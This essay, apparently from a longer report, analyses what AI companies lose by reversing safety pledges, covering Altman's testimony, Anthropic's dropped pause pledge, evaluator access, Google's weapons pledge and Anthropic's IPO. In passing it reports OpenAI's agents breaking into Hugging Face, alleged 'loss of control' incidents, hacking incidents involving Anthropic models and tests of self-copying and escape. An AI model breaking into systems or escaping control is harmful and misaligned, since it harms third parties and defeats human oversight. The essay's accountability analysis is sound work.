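Making a pledge in front of a government adds to the consequences of breaking it only if that government is willing to punish a breach. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them on the day of the signing. The task force that deals with the signatories has the job of keeping America ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Its officials might therefore hesitate to penalise a leading American developer for an overdue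 audit.

The administration has also claimed the Accord as an achievement. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", as Basu reports. If a signatory broke its promise, officials who said so in public would be admitting that their own agreement had failed, so they may prefer to extend the deadline. A later administration or a hostile Congress would not have that reason to stay quiet, and could use the signed text as evidence that voluntary promises are not enough.

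## Do AI executives pay for reversing what they said in testimony and essays?

AI executives have so far faced few consequences for reversing what they said, apart from critical headlines. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency to license powerful AI systems. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", and he kept his job. Critics made more specific objections in November 2026, when OpenAI gave outside evaluators less access than Altman had promised that September.

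An executive who changes his mind has not always backed down. He may have made a promise about his company's conduct, such as letting outsiders inspect its models, taken a policy position on what governments should do, or made a factual claim about what has happened, such as whether the company ran a certain test. A witness who knowingly makes a false factual claim to Congress can be prosecuted even if he is not under oath, but he is free to change his policy positions.

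Strictly speaking, only a broken promise about conduct can produce an audience cost, but an executive who abandons a policy position may also look inconsistent.

### Altman's testimony on licensing

Altman's 2023 proposal was a policy position. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that he called government intervention "critical" and proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. The law firm Pillsbury lists the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators at the hearing who supported a federal AI agency.

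Supporting a law has a low expected cost when the law is unlikely to pass, and Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. Suppose that a licensing law would cost a company $1 billion, and that the company's endorsement makes the law 1 percentage point more likely to pass. The endorsement then has an expected cost of $10 million, which a large company might gladly pay for the goodwill.

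In May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When senators asked how government approval of models would affect America's position in that race, he said it would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). He still asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). But it is hard to see how an agency could license powerful systems without first approving them.

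GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes Altman's "striking reversal" and notes that a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation. The heads of AMD and the computing company CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft testified beside him, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four urged a hands-off approach. The headlines about Altman's reversal were therefore partly a reaction to his inconsistency. They may have hurt his reputation, but neither he nor OpenAI suffered a visible penalty.

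One reason may be that he was speaking to a different audience. In Tomz's survey, the people who judge the president have read both his threat and his retreat. Altman made his proposal to a Judiciary subcommittee when Democrats controlled the Senate, and he rejected government approval before a different committee when Republicans did. The researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. If so, he may have gained more with the senators in power by changing his position than he lost with anyone else.

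OpenAI's position shifted again in September 2026, when Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. This was closer to Altman's view in 2023, but OpenAI could still say it was consistent with his 2025 testimony, because mandatory rules need not require approval before release. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face. The break-in could have changed OpenAI's mind, or given it a reason to look responsible.

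Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also changed his policy position in 2026. Anthropic had supported laws requiring companies to be transparent about risks. The Decoder reports that in June Amodei said such laws were no longer enough and called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. He cited the effect of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model on cybersecurity. Levy and colleagues found that people judge a reversal less harshly when the leader has new information, and outsiders could check at least some of the information Amodei cited. He was also moving towards stricter rules, so the people who follow safety commitments most closely had less reason to object.

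### What Amodei and Altman promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He explicitly said this didn't mean halting training. The essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A company that endorses such a letter takes only a policy position unless it also says what it will do itself, because it can favour a slower industry without promising to slow down alone.

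Amodei proposed three steps, and only the first was a promise:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess its models, including during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
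3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He wrote of the first step that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now." The commitment did not depend on what competitors did, although he called on governments to require them to match it. The other steps depend on other companies and governments, so Anthropic can't break a promise about them by continuing at its current speed.

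Anthropic kept this distinction in its prospectus for investors. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will host evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also reads it as making recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan. Amodei had written in the essay that companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, but an investor reading the prospectus and a safety researcher reading the essay could form very different impressions of the company's plans.

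Altman replied on X the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the approach too. That was a promise about conduct, but Altman gave no deadline and left the details to Amodei's essay. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which didn't commit xAI to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

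### What the companies had done by December 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, were working inside the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they had roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The evaluators could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encouraged staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on similar risks.

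These terms came close to what Amodei had promised, though Anthropic had not offered all of them at first. NDTV cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets, before Anthropic became more open. Amodei's public promise may have given METR more leverage in those talks, or Anthropic may simply have wanted the arrangement to work.

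Either way, the promise was fairly easy to keep. Anthropic had to provide desks and laptops and accept some risk of leaks and embarrassing findings, but it didn't have to delay a model. Keeping this promise is weak evidence that it would keep one that cost billions in sales.

OpenAI took longer. Around the start of October it fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and feared that it would retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI denied both, saying in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it was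 still "committed to embedding external assessors".

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the projects but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. The table compares the projects with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
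|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people based at the company | Apollo has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate topic for each, such as one large training run for METR |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Material agreed for each project, with limits on which staff they can talk to |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, with redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

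The biggest omission is verification that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei wanted this to be the evaluators' main job, but Zvi notes that none of the four projects at OpenAI does it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluation team. Anthropic has a similar problem, since it also decides which evaluators to invite.

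OpenAI still did more than it had before. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators spent only six days on site, Mother Jones reports. The company also called the November agreements a first phase, and Transluce may return in early 2027 with broader access. Because Altman set no deadline, OpenAI can say it is still working to keep his promise. By December it had kept part of the promise, and nobody could be sure whether the rest was late or abandoned.

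### What did falling short cost?

The reaction to OpenAI's agreements is unusually good evidence that critics mind a broken promise for its own sake, because at least one critic, Zvi, was glad the assessments were happening and thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators. He would presumably have criticised a company less for signing the same agreements if it had never promised anything, though he would still have wanted broader access.

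Altman and OpenAI had lost little else by December. California sued the company in the same week as the announcement, which is potentially far more serious than criticism from commentators, but the lawsuit is not an audience cost. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and of putting growth before safety. He could have made those accusations even if Altman had never mentioned evaluators.

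OpenAI may also have reduced the criticism by citing a different promise. It said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies had agreed to outside checks of their safety controls. Zvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which was much more demanding. A company that has made two promises on the same subject can say it kept the weaker one, and journalists who don't remember the stronger one may repeat that account.

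### Is a named promise harder to escape?

A promise from a named executive is easier to hold against someone than a company document. Anyone can understand "Altman said evaluators would have employee-like access" without reading a long policy. A company can also replace a document with a new version, while an executive who is still in office can't blame the promise on a predecessor. But it is often harder to say exactly what would break an executive's promise.

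Staff can also use such a promise inside the company. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He says nobody had a good answer. His question apparently didn't change the terms, and the dispute over his dismissal may make other employees less willing to ask similar questions.

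Personal promises are weak because they lack detail. Altman did not define "employee-like", and employees of the same company can have very different access. Amodei made an even less testable promise in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't observe what Anthropic's leaders believe, so they could hardly show that this condition had been met.

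In the same essay, Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. This would reward a company for practices that recruits can see. It gives less reason to keep a promise if recruits can't tell whether the company is following the practice or has only announced it. A rival can also match an announcement quickly, as Altman did within a day of Amodei's.

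### Does founder control protect an executive who backs down?

Founder control makes it harder for shareholders to punish Amodei, which could help him keep a promise as well as break one. Suppose investors would punish a chief executive with a severity of 6 for keeping an expensive safety promise, and staff would punish him with a severity of 4 for breaking it. He would do better to break it. If founder control reduced the investors' punishment to 1 and left the staff's at 4, he would do better to keep it. If it also protected him completely from the staff's punishment, he would again do better to break it.

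Anthropic's arrangement seems closest to the case in which only investors lose their power. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but employees can still resign and researchers can still refuse to join. The effect therefore depends largely on whether employees, potential recruits and Amodei's fellow founders care about the promise.

Altman has no founders' share of that kind to protect him, and OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023. The board reportedly acted after he misled its members, an allegation about private conduct rather than a public reversal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95 percent of staff signed a letter demanding his return. An investigation later found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Employees who wanted him to stay protected him, and they could withdraw their support if they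 came to care enough about a broken promise.

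## What did it cost AI companies to drop their own pledges?

AI companies that dropped their own pledges drew public criticism and lost the trust of some people who follow AI safety, but they suffered no financial loss that outsiders can measure. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026 and nine months later completed the largest stock-market listing on record. The listing doesn't prove that the withdrawal did no financial harm, because Anthropic was growing so fast that even a large penalty could have gone unnoticed. In the same week as the withdrawal, the US government punished the company far more visibly for refusing to drop its limits on military use.

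### What Anthropic promised

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its newest model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe, such as an attack with biological weapons, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. A model would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

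Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the requirements for their AI Safety Level (ASL). It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In a footnote on how to classify models, it added that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too. But Anthropic also said that the commitments would evolve, and it set out a process for changing them.

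Anthropic repeated the promise several times. In its 2023 announcement, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell too far behind. For that year's AI safety summit in Britain, it said that if a model had certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not release it or train more powerful ones until safeguards were in place. In October 2024, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

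The exceptions grew over the same period, as GovAI documents.

| Version | Commitment to pause | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Yes | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2024 | Yes | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 2026 | No | None needed, since Anthropic only recommends the strictest safeguards to the whole industry |

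The 2024 exception was broad enough to cover ordinary competition. GovAI concludes that the pledge had always been conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave people the impression it was binding and didn't correct them. An audience can only punish a company for breaking a promise the audience thinks it made, so that impression mattered more than the footnotes. It also helps explain why some people felt deceived in 2026 while others thought Anthropic had only made an old exception easier to see.

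Anthropic seems to have failed to keep a smaller promise before it withdrew the large one. In 2023 it committed to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. It switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, yet in February 2026 it described ASL-4 and higher levels as largely undefined. The company could reply that it had revised the policy in the meantime, or that it had switched on the safeguards as a precaution without concluding that any model had definitely crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

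### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic mainly argued that its rivals had made no equivalent promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models. In the policy, the company argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

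Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends largely on how others would respond. If competitors took Anthropic's customers, more people would use models from companies that Anthropic considers less careful. But GovAI points out that a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments and other companies to act together. Because a pause is unusually expensive, it would have been stronger evidence of Anthropic's concern than another warning. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger, because Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to pause.

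Anthropic also said that its own tests were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to adopt safeguards together, but it couldn't make that case convincingly while it was unsure whether it had reached one.

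Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

In experiments, people were more forgiving of a leader who had new information. The argument about competition is hard to present as new information, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and wrote its first policy knowing that they might not follow.

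GovAI also reports the argument that the pledge had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a higher threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a general problem with pledges that take effect only when the company itself declares a danger. A larger penalty for breaking the pledge gives the company more reason to keep it, but also more reason to decide that its conditions have not yet been met.

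### Was withdrawing cheaper than breaking the promise?

Withdrawing a pledge in advance probably does a company less harm than breaking it, because no single dangerous release draws people's attention. GovAI thinks that if Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards while its pledge still applied, it would have faced heavy public scrutiny and possibly new regulation. After withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that a model's risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway. GovAI expects a much weaker reaction to that.

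Suppose a company would gain 6 units of value from training a new model. It would lose 10 in trust if it broke its pledge to do so, but only 3 if it withdrew the pledge first. Breaking the pledge would leave the company 4 worse off, so it won't do that, but withdrawing the pledge and then training the model would leave it 3 better off. The prospect of losing 10 therefore can't stop the company from training the model as long as it can withdraw the pledge at a smaller loss. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy from the start, so its pledge was only as strong as people's willingness to punish a revision.

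There is still a good argument for withdrawing openly. GovAI considers whether Anthropic should have paused if safeguards fell behind, kept the pledge and used the exception when necessary, or dropped the pledge and explained why. It prefers dropping the pledge openly, partly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the risk. If audiences punished open withdrawal more than the quiet use of an exception, companies would be encouraged to write more exceptions.

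### How people reacted in 2026

Journalists treated the change to Anthropic's policy as a retreat. Futurism wrote that Anthropic had dropped its core safety commitment and might be following OpenAI, which had also started with high principles. Semafor reported that the new policy replaced an automatic halt with more flexible responses. The main damage among people who followed the policy closely was that they expected less of Anthropic. Zvi reports that many now expected the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business.

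Lower expectations hurt Anthropic if it later needs people to believe a promise, which is the harm Guisinger and Smith's model would predict. But GovAI's analysts were less worried than others about losing the pledge, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their first reaction to the new policy was negative, but they became more positive after studying it, mainly because Anthropic had promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

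Anthropic described those goals as non-binding but said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company, according to GovAI. It was still asking an audience to judge it, but on smaller promises. One goal, which Anthropic both set and graded itself, was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic paid to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

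Staff didn't visibly leave in large numbers. When a researcher resigned publicly that September, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes, most of which had been directed at OpenAI. The researcher wrote that people at Anthropic understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic was already in that race before it withdrew its pledge.

Anthropic also paused twice after it withdrew its promise to pause. That summer it halted some training after hacking incidents involving its models. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw this as a result of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which Anthropic's leaders had signed. On 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve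 safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). These decisions may have reassured people who cared mainly about what the company did. They would do less to reassure people who wanted a promise they could rely on, since a company can choose to end a voluntary pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called Anthropic "frustrating" that October. He credited it with bold stands that had required some sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, but thought neither was enough, adding that even the best of the alternatives can fall short of what the situation requires. Critics who think this way can't easily punish Anthropic, because the customers and recruits they persuade to leave might go to a company they trust even less.

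### The MisAnthropic Statement

The most organised reaction came nine months after the withdrawal. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories, who numbered at least 80 according to The National, said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that served its interests, and racing to build AI that improves itself after warning that such AI could escape human control.

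The February withdrawal was central to the accusation, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments. The signatories also claimed that Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. According to Mint, CAIS also accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

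The signatories included Max Tegmark, who wants AI development to slow down, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of speeding it up. Verdon had no obvious reason to regret the loss of a promise to pause, so if he objected to the withdrawal at all, he was probably objecting to the inconsistency rather than to the new policy. Chaudoin's surveys suggest that this would be unusual, since supporters of a policy rarely mind when it breaks a commitment.

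But the statement made several charges, and people could sign it for different reasons. An accelerationist might mainly dislike Anthropic's support for regulation. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed, and people with ties to other AI companies may have had commercial reasons to criticise a rival. Tegmark focused on inconsistency, saying that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but boasted to prospective investors that self-improving AI was their "competitive advantage".

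CAIS timed its accusation well, because investors were paying more attention to Anthropic that week than ever before. Tegmark urged them to think twice about buying the shares. A real critic can hold an accusation until the company most needs people's trust, and surveys of audience costs can't capture that delay.

### The listing

Investors still bought the shares, and demand was strong enough for Anthropic to set the price at $83 on the day CAIS published the statement, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Bloomberg, as cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*, put total demand at more than $500 billion. The offering raised about $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees. The founders themselves sold a small part of the shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble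 for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more, which brought the public offering to $93.5 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The previous record was SpaceX's $85.7 billion in June.

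The price moved sharply over the next two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | Offered at $83.00 |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| 24 November | Closed at $81.91 |
| 25 November | Fell as low as $73.85 |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45 |
| 3 December | Closed at $121.04 |

Investors gave mostly financial explanations for the share price's fall below $83, which some might read as an audience cost. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* reports complaints about how the banks distributed the shares and concern that there were too many for the market to absorb. Technology shares were also falling generally, and Cyprus Mail notes that the price was about 40 times the past year's sales. Mint mentions public concern about AI safety after a series of hacking incidents, but not the withdrawn pledge.

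Anthropic's low share price didn't last long. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* describes a six-day rally that erased the losses by 3 December.

The rally is no better as evidence that investors like safety. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the shares rose about 16 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the pause in releases. They had already risen more than 10 percent in the previous session. The investment bank Baird began covering the shares the same day and predicted a price of $125, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. At most, the rally shows that the pause didn't set off an obvious sell-off.

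### Why the listing doesn't show that the cost was zero

Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February, so there is no share price to compare just before and just after the withdrawal. The closest substitutes are the valuations from two private funding rounds. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in a round that closed on 12 February, twelve days before it published the new policy. On 28 May it announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Excluding the new money, the May valuation was $900 billion, about 2.4 times the February valuation.

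A lot else changed in those three months. Investors may have thought Anthropic was worth $900 billion despite the withdrawal, or partly because of it. Tech Trenches, a harsh critic of the company, also says the dates don't prove that the money caused the policy change.

Growth on this scale can hide a large penalty. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 1,300 percent higher than a year earlier, according to WGCU. Suppose keeping the pledge would have raised revenue by another 5 percent, to about $17.1 billion, and growth to about 1,370 percent. Dropping it would then have cost the company about $800 million in six months, but nobody could have detected the loss from the accounts, because they don't show how much the company would have grown otherwise.

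The share price has the same problem. A 2 percent loss for a company worth $1.5 trillion is $30 billion, more than most safety measures would cost. But Anthropic's shares moved by 6 percent or more on several days for reasons unrelated to any pledge, so a 2 percent reaction to the MisAnthropic Statement would not have stood out. The statement also came nine months after the withdrawal, so investors could easily have priced in the new policy by then.

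Prospective buyers' estimates of the company's value changed by hundreds of billions of dollars before the listing, after news about profits and markets, which is another reason not to read too much into the final valuation. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that buyers thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion in early October. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to around $1.2 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4 percent in a day.

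There is also no similar company to compare Anthropic with. OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ from it in size, products and reputation, and both had weakened their own commitments by July 2026. The selection effect is another problem, because a company that expected to lose a great deal by withdrawing a pledge might never have withdrawn it.

We can still rule out a penalty severe enough to threaten Anthropic's business, because the company raised record sums, kept its leaders and continued to sell its products after the withdrawal. A penalty of a few percent remains possible.

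### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic has also faced accusations that it broke a promise it may never have made. In March 2024 it released the Claude 3 models and said that the largest, Opus, did better than its rivals on most common tests. Some people in the AI safety community objected that the company's leaders had given them the impression that it would not build models more capable than those its competitors had already released. Defenders replied that Anthropic had never made such a commitment in public.

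Both sides had some evidence. Anthropic had once held Claude back until a rival released a similar product, and had said in its early public writing that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But it had also openly argued that safety research required advanced models, a belief that Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described in July 2023, eight months before Claude 3 came out. Readers of that article would have had little reason to expect the company to stay behind its rivals.

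A promise not to "push the frontier" could also mean never having the best model, or only not making the whole industry move faster. A company that released a model slightly better than any other could claim to have kept the second kind of promise, because its rivals would soon have built something similar anyway.

The dispute was difficult to settle because there was no agreed text. People who remembered a private conversation could lower their own opinion of Anthropic, but they couldn't easily persuade anyone who hadn't been there. Weeks's theory requires an audience to act together, which it can hardly do if its members disagree about whether anyone broke a promise. Critics of the February 2026 withdrawal had an easier task because they could compare two versions of the same document.

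The people who complained about Claude 3 may also have been objecting to the release itself. Many of them thought more capable models were dangerous and would have disliked such a release from any company. The promise they remembered gave them another reason to be angry with Anthropic in particular, but there is no way to tell how much it added.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI's pledge was more precise. In July 2023 it announced a new team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the next four years.

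Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune soon reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it close to the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Even a pledge with a number in it could be disputed. OpenAI had promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2 percent of the new total. The four-year period also ran until 2027, so OpenAI could say in 2024 that it still had time. Because OpenAI didn't publish how it divided its computing power, outsiders had to rely on what former employees told journalists.

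OpenAI lost senior researchers, including Leike, who joined Anthropic, and it received a lot of bad publicity. This is one of the clearest cases of staff penalizing an AI company after it fell short of a pledge. Investors were less concerned, and that October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion.

Leike's complaint was mostly about policy. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on safety, and a shortage of computing power would have hindered his work even if the company had promised nothing. But the pledge probably made things worse for OpenAI, because it had led researchers to expect resources that didn't arrive and gave journalists a figure to measure the company against. Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret, because he had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman the previous November.

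### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge because its employees protested. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. The company decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which included a promise not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

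In February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not do with AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security.

Human rights groups criticised the change, and some employees complained on internal message boards, but there was no protest on the scale of 2018. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7 percent the next day, probably because Alphabet had just reported disappointing growth in its cloud business and a plan to spend $75 billion, far more than investors expected. That summer Google was one of four AI companies to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, NDTV reports.

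Google's employees seem to have cared more about the company's policy than about whether it kept its promises. In 2018 Google had not broken any promise about weapons, but it had a specific military contract that people could oppose. In 2025 it withdrew a public promise without announcing any particular weapon. If employees mainly minded broken promises, the 2025 decision should have provoked the larger protest, but the 2018 contract did.

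However, employees had also lost power. In 2024 Google had fired dozens of people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, so those who objected a year later had reason to fear for their jobs. A weak protest could therefore mean either that employees no longer cared or that they were afraid to object.

### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons peaked the same week the company withdrew its pause pledge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to allow unrestricted use of the company's models, or Anthropic would lose its contract. NDTV reports that officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could give the military more authority to use the models without Anthropic's approval.

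Anthropic held its position, which led to the ban on federal use of its models and the supply-chain designation. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The designation mattered more because it could frighten other customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

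The government was clearly punishing the policy, since Anthropic could have avoided the punishment by dropping its limits.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, counts the weakened pledge and the Pentagon dispute among a series of contradictions in the company's conduct over six months. Another possible reading is that Anthropic gave up a promise that would have made it lose the race with its competitors and kept one, in the Pentagon dispute, that it could afford. Keeping that promise cost more than expected from the size of the contract, so it is better evidence of sincerity than keeping a cheap promise would have been.

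The public's reaction to Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is almost impossible to isolate, because within days people who might have been angry about it were praising the company for refusing to drop another safeguard. Anthropic seems to have gained users that week, but we can't infer from that how many it would have lost over the pause pledge alone.

### How users reacted to OpenAI's Pentagon contract

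Hours after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman had just said he shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI said its contract was consistent with those limits. Many users didn't believe the company, and some organised a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions.

The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent on 28 February compared with the day before. Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps the same weekend. Users could easily act on their disapproval by switching to Claude, a close substitute whose maker had just refused the terms they disliked.

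A one-day jump in uninstalls is a poor measure of lasting damage, because deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription and people can reinstall it later. OpenAI's revenue recovered from any loss. In the autumn it told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers. As with Anthropic, growth that large could hide the permanent loss of some customers.

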